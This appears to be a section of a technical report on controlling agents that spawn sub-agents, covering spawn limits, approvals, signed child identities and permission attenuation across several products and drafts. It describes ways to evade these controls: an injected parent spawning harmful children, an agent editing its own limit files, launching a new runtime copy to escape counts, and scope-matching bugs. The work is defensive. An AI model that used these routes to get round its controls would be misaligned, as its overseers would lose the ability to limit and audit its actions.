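| Claude Code and its Agent SDK | 3 | – | 20 | Explicitly unlimited | No spending cap unless an SDK developer sets one |
| OpenClaw | 1 (range 1–5) | 5 active (range 1–20) | 8 | – | No time limit unless the owner or caller sets one |
| ClickHouse (beta) | 5 | 10 listed | – | 50 distinct children per run, 100 loaded configurations per request | – |

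The Codex, OpenClaw and ClickHouse figures date from May 2026. The Claude Code figures apply from release 2.1.219 onward, and Anthropic warns that earlier releases lacked some of the limits or had different defaults.

The numbers are not directly comparable. ClickHouse's limits of ten children per agent and a depth of five would allow the tree of 111,111 agents in the earlier calculation, but its limits on distinct children and configurations take effect long before that. Those limits apply to descriptions of agents, though, and an agent with self-spawn turned on can run several copies from one description.

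Claude Code's limit of 20 has exceptions besides the resumed children described earlier. A user can start a fork of the conversation when all 20 places are taken, and sessions in a mode called ultracode are exempt. Agents that belong to workflows or agent teams have separate limits. An owner who needs a firm ceiling has to add up these limits or turn the features off.

OpenClaw's documentation contradicts itself about spawn depth. It states that the depth limit can be set as high as 5, but also that an agent at depth 2 can never spawn. A team that depends on either statement should test it on its own installation.

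OpenAI advises owners to leave Codex's depth limit at 1 unless they specifically need children to spawn children. With a higher limit, a broad instruction to delegate can repeat at each layer and raise the cost, even though the limit on open threads still applies.

Some products also instruct the model to delegate less. Claude Opus 5 spawns children more readily than earlier Claude models, so Claude Code's standard prompt instructs it not to spawn any unless asked. Anthropic still advises developers to set limits, because the instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

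### When a person should approve a spawn

A full tree of 31 agents would require 30 approvals if a person had to confirm each spawn. Most of the requests would be routine, and a tired reviewer would probably start approving them without reading them. In L3M, a person sets the root's permissions and budget in advance, and the runtime allows any spawn within those bounds without review. It refuses requests that exceed them rather than trimming them to fit.

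Refusing a request that exceeds the bounds is safer than asking a person to approve it. Suppose the runtime asked the team to approve a helper for Reader that would mail the summary. The team does want a summary mailed, so a busy member might well agree. If the runtime refuses, anyone who wants Reader to have this power must change its permissions deliberately, outside a conversation that an attacker may be influencing.

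Approval is more useful for rare spawns that are within the bounds but carry unusual risk. R could legitimately spawn a child with mail:send, but nobody can recall a sent message. A child that will outlive the job, or one of a type the team has never used, also deserves a person's attention. The approval prompt should show the parent, scopes, lifetime and budget from the runtime's records. The parent's own explanation is weaker evidence because a reason written by a model can omit where a value came from, as Eisenach and colleagues note.

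OpenAI says Codex spawns child agents only when the user explicitly asks, so the request serves as approval. It is unclear whether the runtime's code enforces this or the model decides what counts as a request. If the model decides, it might mistake text in a malicious document for a user's request.

The duration of an approval can also widen its scope. In Claude Code, a background child's permission prompt appears in the main session with the child's name. If the user chooses an answer that lasts for the rest of the session, the runtime applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation, so a user who meant to approve one child's action for one task may have approved it for every child.

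An unattended job has nobody available to approve its actions. When Codex cannot show an approval request, the action fails and the parent receives the error. L3M also rejects by default when a disputed call needs a person and none is present. Both are sound choices, because if such actions were allowed by default, an attacker could get them through by waiting until nobody was there to review them.

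### Where the limits are stored

A limit does little if the agent can edit it. Codex can read its depth and thread limits from a configuration file in the project folder, and Claude Code can read its limits from a settings file. Both also load definitions of child agents from the project folder. Fixer's job is to change files in that folder. If the runtime lets it edit the files that hold the limits and definitions, Fixer could raise the depth limit or add tools to Reader's definition.

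Claude Code normally detects an edited agent definition within seconds and uses it for the next spawn. In both products, a project file can replace a built-in agent by using the same name. Claude Code's built-in Explore agent is read-only, but a project file named Explore could define one with write access. A parent would then delegate to it as if it were still read-only.

Whether the edit succeeds depends on the sandbox and the permission mode, which vary between installations. Keeping the limits where no agent can write is safer. In Claude Code, an administrator can deploy agent definitions that override project files of the same name, and an application built on the SDK can pass the limits from its own code. L3M keeps each agent's permissions and budget in storage that the agent's file tools cannot reach. However, an agent that a person has given an unsandboxed command line could rewrite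 its own permissions with a single command, and only the review of that command could prevent this.

A command line may also let an agent bypass the spawn tool by starting a new copy of the runtime. The copy would be a root at depth 0 with its own count, and the original runtime's limits would not cover it. L3M's sandboxed command line has no network access, so a copy started there could not reach a remote model. Under Trujillo's design, the copy would have no certificate and could not use resources that require one. But if it could read its parent's secret key, it could act as the parent without being counted in the registry.

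## Giving the child a signed identity that names its parent

When Summariser calls the ticket system, the ticket system has no record of the spawn. It needs a document it can verify that ties Summariser's name to a key and identifies Summariser's parent as Reader. The child's word alone is not enough, because a child could name whichever parent had the widest permissions.

A spawn ceremony is the fixed sequence of steps that produces this document. The name comes from key ceremonies, in which staff at a certificate authority create its main signing key by following a written script in front of witnesses. A spawn ceremony keeps the script and the written record, but software replaces the witnesses because a busy system may run the sequence hundreds of times an hour.

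### From key pair to first use

The published designs each leave out some steps, so the sequence below combines them. Reader is spawning Summariser.

1. Key pair: the runtime generates a secret key and a matching public key for Summariser, and keeps the secret key where only Summariser's own process can use it.
2. Request: Reader's runtime writes down Summariser's name and public key, the scope tickets:read, a lifetime, the current time and a nonce (a random number for one use only).
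3. Parent's signature: the runtime signs the request with Reader's secret key.
4. Checks: the registry confirms that Reader may create this child with this scope.
5. Credential: the signer issues a document that contains Summariser's public key and names Reader as its parent.
6. Delivery: the runtime hands the credential to Summariser's process and keeps it out of the model's context.
7. Proof of possession: when Summariser first calls the ticket system, the ticket system sends it a fresh random number. Summariser's runtime signs the number, and the ticket system verifies the signature with the public key in the credential.
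8. Log entry: the registry or the runtime records the spawn.

If Reader's process generates Summariser's key pair, Reader has a copy of Summariser's secret key and can act as Summariser later. The software library *agentic-identity 0.1.0* works this way. It includes a signed acknowledgment from the child, but one function call generates the child's key and signs the acknowledgment with it, before any child is running. The acknowledgment therefore shows only that the parent's process held both keys.

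The spawn request in Trujillo's draft has no field for the child's public key, and the draft doesn't explain who generates the key pair or how it reaches the child. The parent presents its own certificate but doesn't sign the request. Certificates are public, so anyone who has seen Reader's could present it. A builder has to make the requester prove that it holds Reader's secret key, for instance by requiring a connection in which both ends prove they hold their secret keys.

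In the same draft, the registry returns the finished certificate to the parent, which is harmless as long as the child's secret key isn't sent with it. Sending the key through the parent would be a mistake, especially if it enters the parent's context, where an injected instruction could extract it.

Unlike a bearer token, this kind of credential requires proof of possession, so a thief who copies Summariser's certificate cannot answer the ticket system's challenge without the secret key. The details are easy to get wrong, though. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer for networks of agents, in which two agents prove their identities by exchanging signed random numbers. As the paper describes the exchange, each side signs a number that it chose itself. An attacker who had recorded Summariser's reply to some other service could therefore replay it to the ticket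 system, which could not detect that it was old. To prevent this, each side needs to sign the number that the other side chose.

The same exchange produces a "shared secret" by hashing the two numbers and the two signatures. All four values cross the network, so an eavesdropper could compute the secret unless a separate encrypted connection protects the exchange.

### Stopping old requests from working again

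Trujillo's registry enforces the 60-second window described earlier and treats a nonce as used as soon as it arrives, even if the registry then refuses the request.

Suppose Reader requests a Summariser at 10:00:00 while one is already live, and the registry refuses. The first Summariser finishes at 10:00:20. At 10:00:40, an attacker who recorded the refused request sends it again. The timestamp is still fresh and the place is now free, so a registry that stored only the nonces of accepted requests would create a child nobody currently wants. Under Trujillo's rule, the replay fails, and a legitimate retry needs only a new nonce.

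The registry must also store each nonce for at least 120 seconds, which is twice the window. A parent's clock may run fast, so the registry accepts timestamps up to 60 seconds in the future. A request dated 60 seconds ahead stays acceptable for 120 seconds after it first arrives. Kerberos, an older network login protocol, tolerated five minutes of clock error, but Trujillo argues that it had to work with computers whose clocks nobody synchronized.

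### What the credential contains

Trujillo's certificate has two special sections. One copies the child's approved template, and the other names the parent and gives the spawn time and the request's nonce. A root's certificate has no second section, but an agent cannot pose as a root by leaving it out, because only the registry can issue a certificate that verifies. Both sections have the standard "critical" mark, so software that cannot process them must reject the certificate instead of treating it as an ordinary login.

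*PEDIGREE* (Rampalli, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, uses a signed token instead. The token contains the child's identity, public key and scopes, along with the token's own identifier and its issue and expiry times. It also lists the identifiers of the ancestors' tokens and gives a depth, which must equal the length of that list. Summariser's token would list the identifiers of Reader's and R's tokens and give a depth of 2, and Reader would sign it.

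The draft leaves three problems for implementers to resolve. Its example lists the parent before the grandparent, but its instructions tell each parent to append its own identifier, which would put the parent last. Two implementations could therefore read the same list in opposite orders. The draft also relies on a store of used token identifiers to prevent replay, but doesn't specify whether the store is checked when a parent creates a token or each time a child presents it. If it is checked each time, a child could use its token only once. Finally, the token contains the child's public key, but the draft's six verification steps don't include a challenge to prove possession of the matching private key. A resource that followed only those steps would accept a stolen token.

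The agentic-identity library splits the information between a spawn record and a receipt, and the parent signs each one separately.

| Content | Registry certificate | PEDIGREE token | Library record and receipt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child's public key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parent | Parent's identifier | Token identifiers of every ancestor | Parent's identifier and public key |
| Time of spawn | By the registry's clock | By the parent's clock | By the parent's clock |
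| Protection from replay | Nonce from the request | Token's own identifier | None |
| Depth in the tree | No | Yes | No |
| Scopes | Signed | Signed | Signed in the receipt, unsigned in the record |
| Task text | No | No | A short statement of purpose, in the receipt |

In the library, the signature on the record covers the spawn's identifier, type and time, and the identifiers of the parent and child. This binds the child's key, because the library computes each agent's identifier from a hash of its public key, according to Agentra Labs' *API Reference*. The signature doesn't cover the child's scopes, so someone who could edit the stored record could add mail:send to them and the signature would still verify. Comparing the record with the receipt would reveal the change, but the library's function for checking an agent's ancestry reads the scopes from the record and verifies no signatures.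 Neither the record's signature nor the receipt's covers the limits on the child's own spawning. These flaws are in the first release, and later ones, such as *agentic-identity 0.2.5*, may have fixed them.

### Who signs

In Trujillo's design, only the registry may issue a child's certificate. Each agent's certificate includes standard fields that mark its holder as not a certificate authority, and resources must refuse an agent certificate that lacks them. If Reader could issue certificates, it could create children without sending the registry a request. The checks on spawning would then never run, even though every signature would verify.

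In PEDIGREE and the agentic-identity library, the parent signs the child's identity. No central service has to take part, but the parent has to enforce its own limits. The library's code shows the weakness of this arrangement, because the function that creates a child gets the parent's limits from the program that calls it. If the program passes none, the library treats the parent as a root and skips the checks. Rampalli also makes the parent check the limits, but requires whoever receives the token to check them again.

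InterSAGE puts a trusted part of the runtime, called the kernel, between the agent and its keys. The agent can request a signature from the kernel but never has access to the secret key. To spawn a child, the parent requests one with certain permissions from the kernel. The kernel verifies the parent's credential, checks the permissions and the depth, and generates the child's key pair.

The paper is inconsistent about what happens next. It defines an agent's credential, the Agent Identity Card or AIC, as

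AIC = Sign_GAR(DID ∥ K_pub ∥ S_max)

where DID is the agent's identifier, K_pub its public key and S_max the largest set of permissions it may use. The symbol ∥ means that the signature covers the three items joined together, and GAR is the Global Agent Registry, which signs with its own key. In the steps for creating a child, however, the registry issues a card "signed by the parent's key", a key that is never supposed to leave the kernel. Perhaps the kernel signs and the registry records the result, or perhaps both sign. Anyone implementing the design would have to choose, because the choice determines whether a stolen parent key is enough to create a child.

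Zou and colleagues say they prove the design's security properties, but their argument is informal and assumes an honest registry and an uncompromised kernel. They compare InterSAGE with more than 50 related efforts on paper, and leave formal proofs, speed measurements and attack tests to later work. The evidence so far suggests that the architecture is plausible, but none of it comes from a running system.

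### What a thief gains from a parent's key

If a registry signs the certificates, someone who steals Reader's key can act as Reader and use its two scopes. The thief can also ask for a Summariser, but only one at a time, and the registry logs each request. Once the team revokes Reader's certificate, the registry refuses further requests. Theft of the registry's own key would be much more damaging, because the organization would have to reissue every certificate.

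If the parent signs for its children, the thief can create any number of them on a machine the team has never seen. Nobody learns of them until they call a resource. PEDIGREE confines them to Reader's scopes and to the time left on Reader's token, if resources check both. The thief also writes the time of each spawn, and could backdate a child to before the theft. An investigator would then have to distrust every child that Reader ever signed for.

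When a kernel holds the keys, a manipulated model can request signatures but cannot copy the key. How well this protects the key depends on where the kernel stores it. InterSAGE allows three levels of storage: a file that only one account on the machine can read, the operating system's keychain, or an isolated area of the processor. If the key is in a file, an agent whose command line runs under that account could read it. An attacker who took over the kernel would control the keys of every agent it serves.

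For the ticket-handling team, the best combination is to keep agents' keys in the runtime and have the registry sign each child's identity. A manipulated model could then ask for a child but not steal a key, and even someone who had stolen a key could not create a child without the registry counting it.

### Outages and costs

A registry outage stops new spawns, and under Trujillo's rules it may also stop agents that are already running. The rules require a resource to look up whether a certificate is still valid each time it checks one, and to refuse the certificate if the lookup fails. If the same servers issue certificates and answer lookups, one failure stops both new spawns and running agents. A service that is up 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

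A parent that does its own signing can spawn a child without a network connection. But when a resource later needs the tokens of the child's ancestors, those tokens must still be available, even if the ancestors have finished. A local kernel goes down only when the agent's own machine does, but InterSAGE also involves the registry in each new card, so it may be no more resilient than Trujillo's design.

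None of these designs comes with timings, but counting the operations gives a rough estimate. Registry signing adds a network round trip and a database update to every spawn. If that takes 50 milliseconds, twenty spawns in a row add one second, far less than the time twenty agents spend waiting for their models. Parent signing needs only local computation. The agentic-identity library makes three signatures per spawn, and each takes well under a millisecond on ordinary hardware.

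Parent signing moves much of the work to the resource. Under PEDIGREE, a resource verifies the child's token and one for each ancestor, so a child at depth d requires d + 1 signature checks, or three for Summariser. If Summariser made 100 calls and the ticket system cached nothing between them, it would perform 300 checks and fetch 200 ancestor tokens.

### Shared and separate identities

A child agent can run under its parent's identity. In the ZeroClaw agent runtime, a child keeps its parent's unique identifier, permissions, stored secrets and model, according to ZeroClaw's *Delegation & SubAgents*. Only the logs distinguish the two, because the child's run has a separate label and session key there.

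This is a reasonable design, because the runtime has no credential to issue, deliver or revoke. The child cannot outlive its parent's call, since the parent waits for it to finish, and a ZeroClaw child cannot spawn children of its own. Parent and child share an hourly limit on actions and a daily limit on cost. According to a comment in ZeroClaw's source code, an agent could otherwise escape its limits by spawning. A test in the code uses up the parent's hourly actions and confirms that the child's first action fails. Separate identities can let an agent escape limits that a resource sets per identity. If a mail service allows each identity 100 messages an hour, an agent with twenty mail-sending children could send 2,000 through them.

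The first reason to give each child its own identity is attribution. Rampalli gives the example of one child that books flights and another that files expenses, both using their parent's credentials. After an incident, nobody can tell from the credentials which child acted. According to ZeroClaw, its own logs give only a weak signal, since an operator has to notice a new session key in the middle of the parent's turn. The child also writes to memory under the parent's identity, so a poisoned note from the child looks like the parent's own.

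If two agents share an identity, a resource also can't treat them differently. Summariser should have only tickets:read, but if it used Reader's identity, it could access the code repository too. The team could not then revoke Summariser's access without revoking Reader's.

It is reasonable for a child to share its parent's identity when it has the same permissions, runs on the same machine and ends with the call that started it. A child that needs fewer permissions at an outside service, or that may keep running after the call ends, should have its own identity. ZeroClaw has a separate tool, delegate, that passes a task to another configured agent with its own identity. The tool is off by default and works only between agents with the same risk profile.

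Codex may be moving towards giving each agent its own identity. *Agent Identity Stack Complete* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, reports that version 0.121.0 added an optional setting to register an identity for each agent. OpenAI had not documented the format, and the post labels its account of the tokens as speculation. Codex already gives children readable addresses such as /root/agent_a. These addresses show an agent's place in the tree but don't prove it, because any program can write the same text.

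### Twenty identical workers

Trujillo's rule of one template per agent means that giving many workers separate identities takes many signatures. Suppose R needs twenty identical workers to read 200 tickets. Registering their templates takes 40 signatures, two for each. R's own template must then list all twenty, so the team has to certify R again, with two more signatures.

The size limit on the template section of a certificate also caps the number of workers. The section can hold 16,384 bytes, and each child in the list takes up 39 (a 36-character identifier, two quotation marks and a comma). Because the other fields also need space, one parent can name roughly 400 children at most.

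The team could reuse the twenty identities in ten rounds. If each ticket takes a minute and the registry revokes a certificate as soon as its worker finishes, the job takes about ten minutes. If the registry instead waits for 900-second certificates to expire, each of the first nine rounds lasts fifteen minutes, and the job takes about two and a quarter hours.

The identifier belongs to the template, so today's seventh worker has the same identifier in the logs as yesterday's. An investigator needs the spawn nonce or the certificate's serial number to tell them apart.

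In return, the team gets a firm limit on the number of workers and can revoke any one worker without affecting the others. Under PEDIGREE, R could sign twenty tokens immediately with no registration. Rampalli recommends that agents that live less than five minutes use their public key as their identifier. This gives every worker a unique name, but no central count prevents R from creating more than twenty. A builder could also depart from Trujillo's rule and have the registry approve one template for up to twenty workers, each with its own key and identifier. The registry would then have to keep an exact count for each template.

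### What a signature proves

If the registry worked correctly, a valid signature on Summariser's certificate shows that the request was made with Reader's key and passed the checks, but not why Reader requested a child.

A manipulated Reader can therefore spawn a Summariser with a harmful task, and the Summariser's certificate will be valid as long as the request stays within Reader's limits. Zou and colleagues say their protocol does not cover an agent that misuses permissions it legitimately holds, and Trujillo likewise excludes agents' behaviour from his draft. The certificate still gives investigators a starting point afterwards, because it shows that the request came through Reader and not through R.

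Standard certificate software checks signatures and dates, but not scopes such as mail:send. It would accept a child whose certificate grants scopes its parent lacks, so the resource needs its own code to compare the child's scopes with the parent's.

### Hashing the task, the model and the tools

None of these designs puts a hash of the full task text into the credential or the signed spawn record. Adding one would let an investigator confirm exactly what the child was asked to do. A mismatch between the hash and the stored text would show that somebody had changed the text after the spawn. If they matched and the text contained the attacker's paragraph, the investigator would know that the child was compromised from the start.

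A hash suits this purpose because the registry can sign it without seeing customer data in the task. For short texts, the runtime should add a random value before hashing and store that value with the text. Otherwise, someone who saw the hash could hash likely tasks until one matched. The runtime also has to keep the original text, since nobody can recover it from the hash.

The record should include the model version because different models can behave differently on the same task. The OpenClaw flaw showed that a child may be able to change which model another session uses, and ZeroClaw withholds its model-switching tool from children for a similar reason. But if the model runs on a provider's servers, the runtime can record only the version that the provider reports. The signature shows what the runtime declared, but the provider could have changed the model without changing the version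 name.

Listing tools by name is not enough, because a tool's description and input format enter the child's context, and the operator of an external tool can change both after the team has approved it. InterSAGE includes a hash of each tool's interface in the document that authorizes an agent to use that tool, and a hash of each skill's code in the document for that skill. A spawn record could reuse those hashes, so that a changed tool would no longer match the record.

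Hashes match only if both sides compute them from identical bytes, but the same data can be written with different spacing or in a different order. Trujillo therefore requires one standard way of writing every record. One of his three trial implementations does not conform because it writes records differently. He also requires software to reject a record that contains the same field twice. If a record had two fields named "scopes", one program might read the first and another the second, and both would find the signature valid.

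The runtime should compute all of these hashes itself, from the text and tools it actually gives the child, because a manipulated parent could supply the hash of a harmless task. The task hash covers only the child's initial instructions, so the runtime also needs to log each later message with the spawn's identifier.

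## Deriving the child's permissions from the parent's

A certificate records which scopes Summariser holds, but somebody has to work out that list before the registry signs it. Four sets of scopes limit the result: the request (Q), the scopes the parent may delegate (D), the ceiling for the child's role (C) and the policy in force at that moment (P). The child may hold only the scopes that appear in all four:

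S = Q ∩ D ∩ C ∩ P

D can never exceed what the parent holds. Someone on the team writes C in advance for each kind of child.

Suppose Reader may delegate both of its scopes, the ceiling for a Summariser is tickets:read, and the policy allows all four of the team's scopes.

| Reader's request for Summariser | Problem | Scopes left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tickets:read | None | tickets:read |
| tickets:read, repo:read | repo:read is above the role's ceiling | tickets:read |
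| tickets:read, mail:send | Reader cannot delegate mail:send, and it is above the ceiling | tickets:read |
| mail:send | The same | None |
| tickets:read, after the team suspends access to tickets | The policy excludes it | None |

Each set prevents a different problem. Without C, Reader could give Summariser access to code that Summariser doesn't need. Without D, a "mailer" role anywhere in the system would let Reader create a child that sends mail. Without P, a team that discovered a leak would have to wait for old certificates to expire.

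Keeping D smaller than the parent's own scopes is also useful. R needs mail:send for the weekly summary, but its children don't. If the team leaves mail:send out of R's D, a misled R could still send a bad message itself, but it could not create twenty children to send more.

Trujillo's registry applies only part of this formula. The live policy limits which children a parent may spawn but not which scopes it may pass on, so the parent may delegate every scope its certificate lists. If the team removed tickets:read from Reader's policy at 10:05, Reader's request for that scope would still pass until the certificate expired.

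The draft also gives two rules for filling in the child's certificate. Under the first, the registry copies the scopes from the child's template unchanged, and under the second, it issues the scopes the parent requested. The two rules give the same result only when the request matches the template exactly. A builder should add a separate signed field for the granted scopes and compute it from all four sets.

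### Refusing a request or trimming it

Taken literally, the formula trims an excessive request. If Reader asks for tickets:read and mail:send, Summariser starts with tickets:read alone. The alternative is to grant the whole request or nothing, so that the spawn succeeds only if

Q ⊆ D ∩ C ∩ P

Trujillo's registry refuses requests for permissions the child cannot have. If a child's definition lists a tool that children cannot use, Claude Code usually leaves it out and starts the child anyway. According to Anthropic, the call to start the child usually fails only when no tool on the list is usable. *AAuth-Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a proposed protocol for authorizing agents, also lets the servers that handle a request grant less than the agent asked for.

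Trimming lets a job continue, and the parent does not have to know the exact limits. However, the child may start work without a permission its parent believes it has. A Fixer without repo:write might spend an hour on a repair it cannot save.

Trimming also helps an attacker. A misled Reader could request every scope it had seen named and receive all the ones it was allowed without causing an error. Under refusal, the same request fails, and Trujillo's registry logs it because repeated refusals are evidence of an attempted attack.

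Refusal lets the attacker stop work, since a Reader that adds mail:send to every request can no longer spawn anything. For the ticket-handling team, a stalled job does much less harm than leaked files. Refusal is therefore the better rule for requests that a model writes while running. Trimming is tolerable in a definition that a person wrote, if the runtime reports what it removed.

### From capabilities to signed mandates

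Attenuation is the rule that authority must not grow at any step of delegation. It comes from capability systems, an approach to operating-system design that began in the 1960s. In these systems, a program holds unforgeable references, each of which identifies an object and gives the right to use it. The program can pass on a reference or a weaker version of it, such as a read-only one, but it cannot pass on a reference it never had. The system therefore does not need to separately compare the child's permissions with the parent's.

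Macaroons, a token design from 2014, brought attenuation to web services. The service that issues a macaroon computes a value from a secret key K and the token's identifier, using a keyed hash called HMAC. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, or caveat, and replace the value with a new one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id),  sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the i-th caveat. The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest value. Reader could add the caveat "tickets only" and hand the result to Summariser without contacting anyone. Summariser could add further caveats, but to remove one it would need an earlier value, which it cannot compute from the latest. The service knows K, so it can recompute the whole sequence and check it.

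*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) builds on this earlier work. Mandato is a proxy between agents and their tools that checks each call against a mandate, a signed document that specifies what an agent may do. A mandate contains a set of grants Σ, a set of conditions Γ such as permitted hours, and a validity window V. Each grant covers one tool or family of tools and can restrict the tool's inputs, set a quota and require a person's confirmation.

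If its mandate allows delegation, an agent can issue a sub-mandate to another agent, subject to

Σ′ ⊆ Σ,  Γ′ ⊇ Γ,  V′ ⊆ V

where the marked symbols belong to the sub-mandate. The sign for conditions points the other way because each extra condition removes authority. A fourth rule keeps human oversight from weakening, so a call that needed confirmation under the parent's mandate still needs it under the child's.

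Suppose R may mail five named colleagues between 09:00 and 17:00, and a person must confirm each message. R could let a child mail two of them between 09:00 and 10:00, still with confirmation. It could not let a child mail a sixth address, send mail at 18:00 or skip confirmation. Comparing scope names would not reveal the skipped confirmation, because both agents hold mail:send.

Implementers would still have to settle some details. Read strictly, Σ′ ⊆ Σ requires every grant in the sub-mandate to be an exact copy of one in the parent's. A grant for two of the parent's five addresses would fail that test, so implementers should instead check whether the parent's grant covers every call that the child's grant would allow. A child may also inherit a condition it can never meet. For example, a mandate may be valid only in sessions that a particular client opens, which would exclude a child with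 its own client identity.

Racioppi lists how delegation affects quotas as an open question. A quota copied to every child would multiply, just as a copied budget would. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi leaves for future work a machine-checked proof that authority never grows.

### A list fixed at the spawn and checked at every call

The Agent Capability Registry that Cai and colleagues propose decides a child's permissions once and then checks them each time the child acts. When agent a spawns child b, the registry records two sets. One, κ(b), contains the operations that b may perform on other agents, such as spawning. The other, φ(b), contains the tools and services that b may use, and it comes from b's role:

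φ(b) = τ(ρ(b))

Neither set can change afterwards. Whenever b tries to use a tool, a component of the runtime intercepts the call, and the registry permits it only if the tool is in φ(b). A message that reaches the child after the spawn may change what the child tries to do, but cannot add a tool to φ(b).

In the demonstration with the disguised audio file, the child did not need a command line, so the registry would have refused its first command. Fixer is a harder case because it needs a command line to run the code's tests. Once the command line is in φ(Fixer), a check on only the tool's name also permits the commands that installed the malicious program. The builder also needs to limit the tool's inputs or run the tool in a sandbox.

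The registry also does not let a parent grant permissions it does not hold. This conflicts with the equation above whenever the child's role includes a tool the parent lacks, because the registry would have to either refuse the child or record less than the role's full set. Writing the rule as φ(b) = τ(ρ(b)) ∩ φ(a) removes the conflict.

The rule for stopping agents has a similar problem. Agent b may hold the right to stop agent c only if b is c's parent. But b is registered before it has any children, and its set of permissions can never change, so on a strict reading it could never gain the right to stop them. A builder could record a general right to stop children and check the parent-child link when the agent uses that right.

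Fixing the sets has another drawback. If the team suspends access to tickets while Summariser is running, Summariser's entry still contains tickets:read. The team must then stop Summariser or have the ticket system reject its requests.

### Where a subset test goes wrong

The result of a subset check depends on how the software compares the sets' members.

Wildcards can grant permissions that nobody intended. Suppose Reader holds repo:read and requests repo:* for a child. If the programmer compares the two with a standard pattern-matching function and treats the request as the pattern, the function reports that repo:* matches repo:read, and the child can then write to the repository as well. Even if the comparison is correct, a wildcard can cover permissions that are added later. If the ticket system adds tickets:delete, every agent that holds tickets:* gains the power to delete tickets,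 although nobody decided that it should. Mandato avoids this by matching a family of tools against the server's list when the mandate takes effect, and never by a free pattern at the time of a call.

A similar problem arises with file paths. If the software only checked that the child's path begins with the parent's, an agent confined to /work/tickets could create a child with access to /work/tickets-private. The check would also accept /work/tickets/../keys, which leads to /work/keys because the two dots go up one folder. The software has to resolve the path first, including any links, and then compare it folder by folder.

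People and programs can both confuse permission names that look alike. A reviewer may approve a template without noticing that a Cyrillic letter in a familiar-looking scope name makes it refer to a different scope. Programs can do so when two components compare names differently. If the registry ignores capitalization but a resource treats Tickets:Read as a separate, wider permission, a child could obtain that permission from a parent that holds only tickets:read.

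The empty set is a subset of every set, so a request for no scopes always passes a subset check. If the runtime then treats an empty list as "no restriction", the child receives every permission.

Numeric limits must be compared separately, because two agents can both hold `mail:send` while one is limited to 10 messages an hour and the other to 1,000. The child's maximums must be no higher than the parent's, and its minimums, such as the number of people who must approve a payment, must be no lower.

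Lifetimes are easy to get wrong too. Trujillo recommends that a child's certificate have a total lifetime no longer than its parent's. If Reader's certificate lasts 3,600 seconds and has 300 left, a new 900-second certificate for Summariser follows that advice but expires ten minutes after Reader's. Rampalli avoids this by limiting the child's certificate to the time remaining on the parent's.

Comparing only scopes may miss important differences between parent and child. OpenClaw's sandbox flaws show that a child with the same tools as its parent can be far more powerful if it runs outside the parent's sandbox. A builder should also compare sandbox modes, approval settings, time limits and quotas, and refuse any request that contains a field the software does not recognize. Mandato similarly denies a call if the mandate contains a constraint outside its fixed language.

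### Exact names or a proof

Trujillo removes several of these problems by giving scopes no internal structure. Two scopes are the same only if every byte is identical. There are no wildcards or hierarchies, and `write:data` does not imply `read:data`. A scope may contain only lowercase English letters, digits, colons, underscores and hyphens, up to 64 characters. This character set excludes letters from other alphabets that look like English ones, although in some typefaces the digit 1 still looks like the letter l. The registry must refuse an empty request.

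Giving each repository its own scopes makes the list of names long. If the team has 300 repositories and wants separate permission to read and write each one, it needs 600 scopes. If names average 30 characters, each takes an average of 33 bytes with its quotation marks and comma, so the full list takes 19,800 bytes. The certificate's template section holds only 16,384 bytes, so no agent could hold all 600 scopes. A single repo:write scope fits easily but covers every repository. Whenever the team adds a repository with its own scopes, it must also recertify the affected agents.

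A scope cannot contain slashes or dots, so it cannot include an ordinary file path, and AAuth's own example, data.read, would need a new name. Matching also does not establish what a name means. Trujillo leaves that to each resource, so two services could attach different powers to the same scope.

Rampalli's PEDIGREE compares what policies permit. A child's policy M_c is narrower than or equal to its parent's policy M_p if, for every action and resource,

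M_c permits it ⇒ M_p permits it

For policies written in Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon Web Services, an analysis program has to prove this statement. A proof can handle patterns that exact matching forbids, because it covers every request a pattern could match. The draft also allows policies in Datalog and Rego, but does not explain how to carry out the proof for them.

Another gap in PEDIGREE is that the final decision depends on the agent's policy and a ceiling that the operator sets for all agents, but not on the list of scopes. In the draft's example, the token lists permission to read and write a calendar, while the agent's policy permits reading any file. A resource that followed the decision rule alone would let that agent read files, so a safe implementation has to check the scopes too.

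### What a child receives when nobody chooses

In practice, the request (Q in the formula) often comes from a default setting. The defaults in Claude Code, OpenClaw and ZeroClaw set Q to almost everything the parent has, and the child receives almost all of it unless somebody has written a ceiling. Claude Code does not prompt the user simply because a child is being started, but the runtime checks the child's later calls against the session's permission rules.

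Claude Code lets developers limit a child's tools with a list of permitted tools, a list of forbidden ones, or both. If a tool is on both lists, the runtime withholds it. The permitted list is safer over time because it excludes tools added later. With only a forbidden list, a child can receive the tools of a newly connected mail server.

In OpenAI's Codex, a child starts with the user's current sandbox policy, but a definition file can set a different one, such as read-only. The runtime also reapplies any sandbox or approval choice the user made during the session, even over the file's settings. A read-only reviewer could therefore gain write access because the user had loosened permissions for something else. If the user has tightened permissions, the same rule helps by preventing the file from loosening them. Taking the stricter of the two settings would be safe in both cases.

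If a Codex definition names no external tool servers, the child also inherits the parent's servers. OpenAI's example of a read-only code reviewer names none, so the reviewer would receive the parent's. A sandbox around the reviewer's own commands may not restrict what a remote mail or ticket server does on the reviewer's behalf. Another OpenAI example, a browser debugger, is allowed to write to the workspace, and only its written instructions tell it not to edit the application's code. If an attacker's text overrode those instructions, the sandbox would not stop the edits.

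### Whether attenuation belongs in the protocol

Rampalli correctly says that AAuth "explicitly rejects" attenuation, and criticizes it for this. Hardt states that a later service's permissions need not be a subset of an earlier one's. In his example, a flight-booking service calls a payment processor, which has to charge a card. Charging a card is a different kind of action from booking a flight, so a strict subset rule would block a legitimate purchase.

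AAuth relies on a person server, which represents the user and judges each step against a mission, a user-approved description of the job. Ordinary software can decide whether an agent has the data.read permission. Hardt argues that it cannot decide whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip, and that earlier attempts to give permissions one machine-readable meaning across organizations did not scale. The person server has access to the mission and the agent's reasons and past actions, and it can consult the user. The August 2026 version of *AAuth-Protocol* keeps this argument.

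Hardt's example does show a real drawback of attenuation. If a child can never have more authority than its parent, every agent must hold all the permissions its descendants will need. For an agent at depth 3 to pay for a flight, all four agents from the root down would need permission to pay. Under AAuth, the booking service can obtain that permission when it needs it, without the calling agent ever having to hold it.

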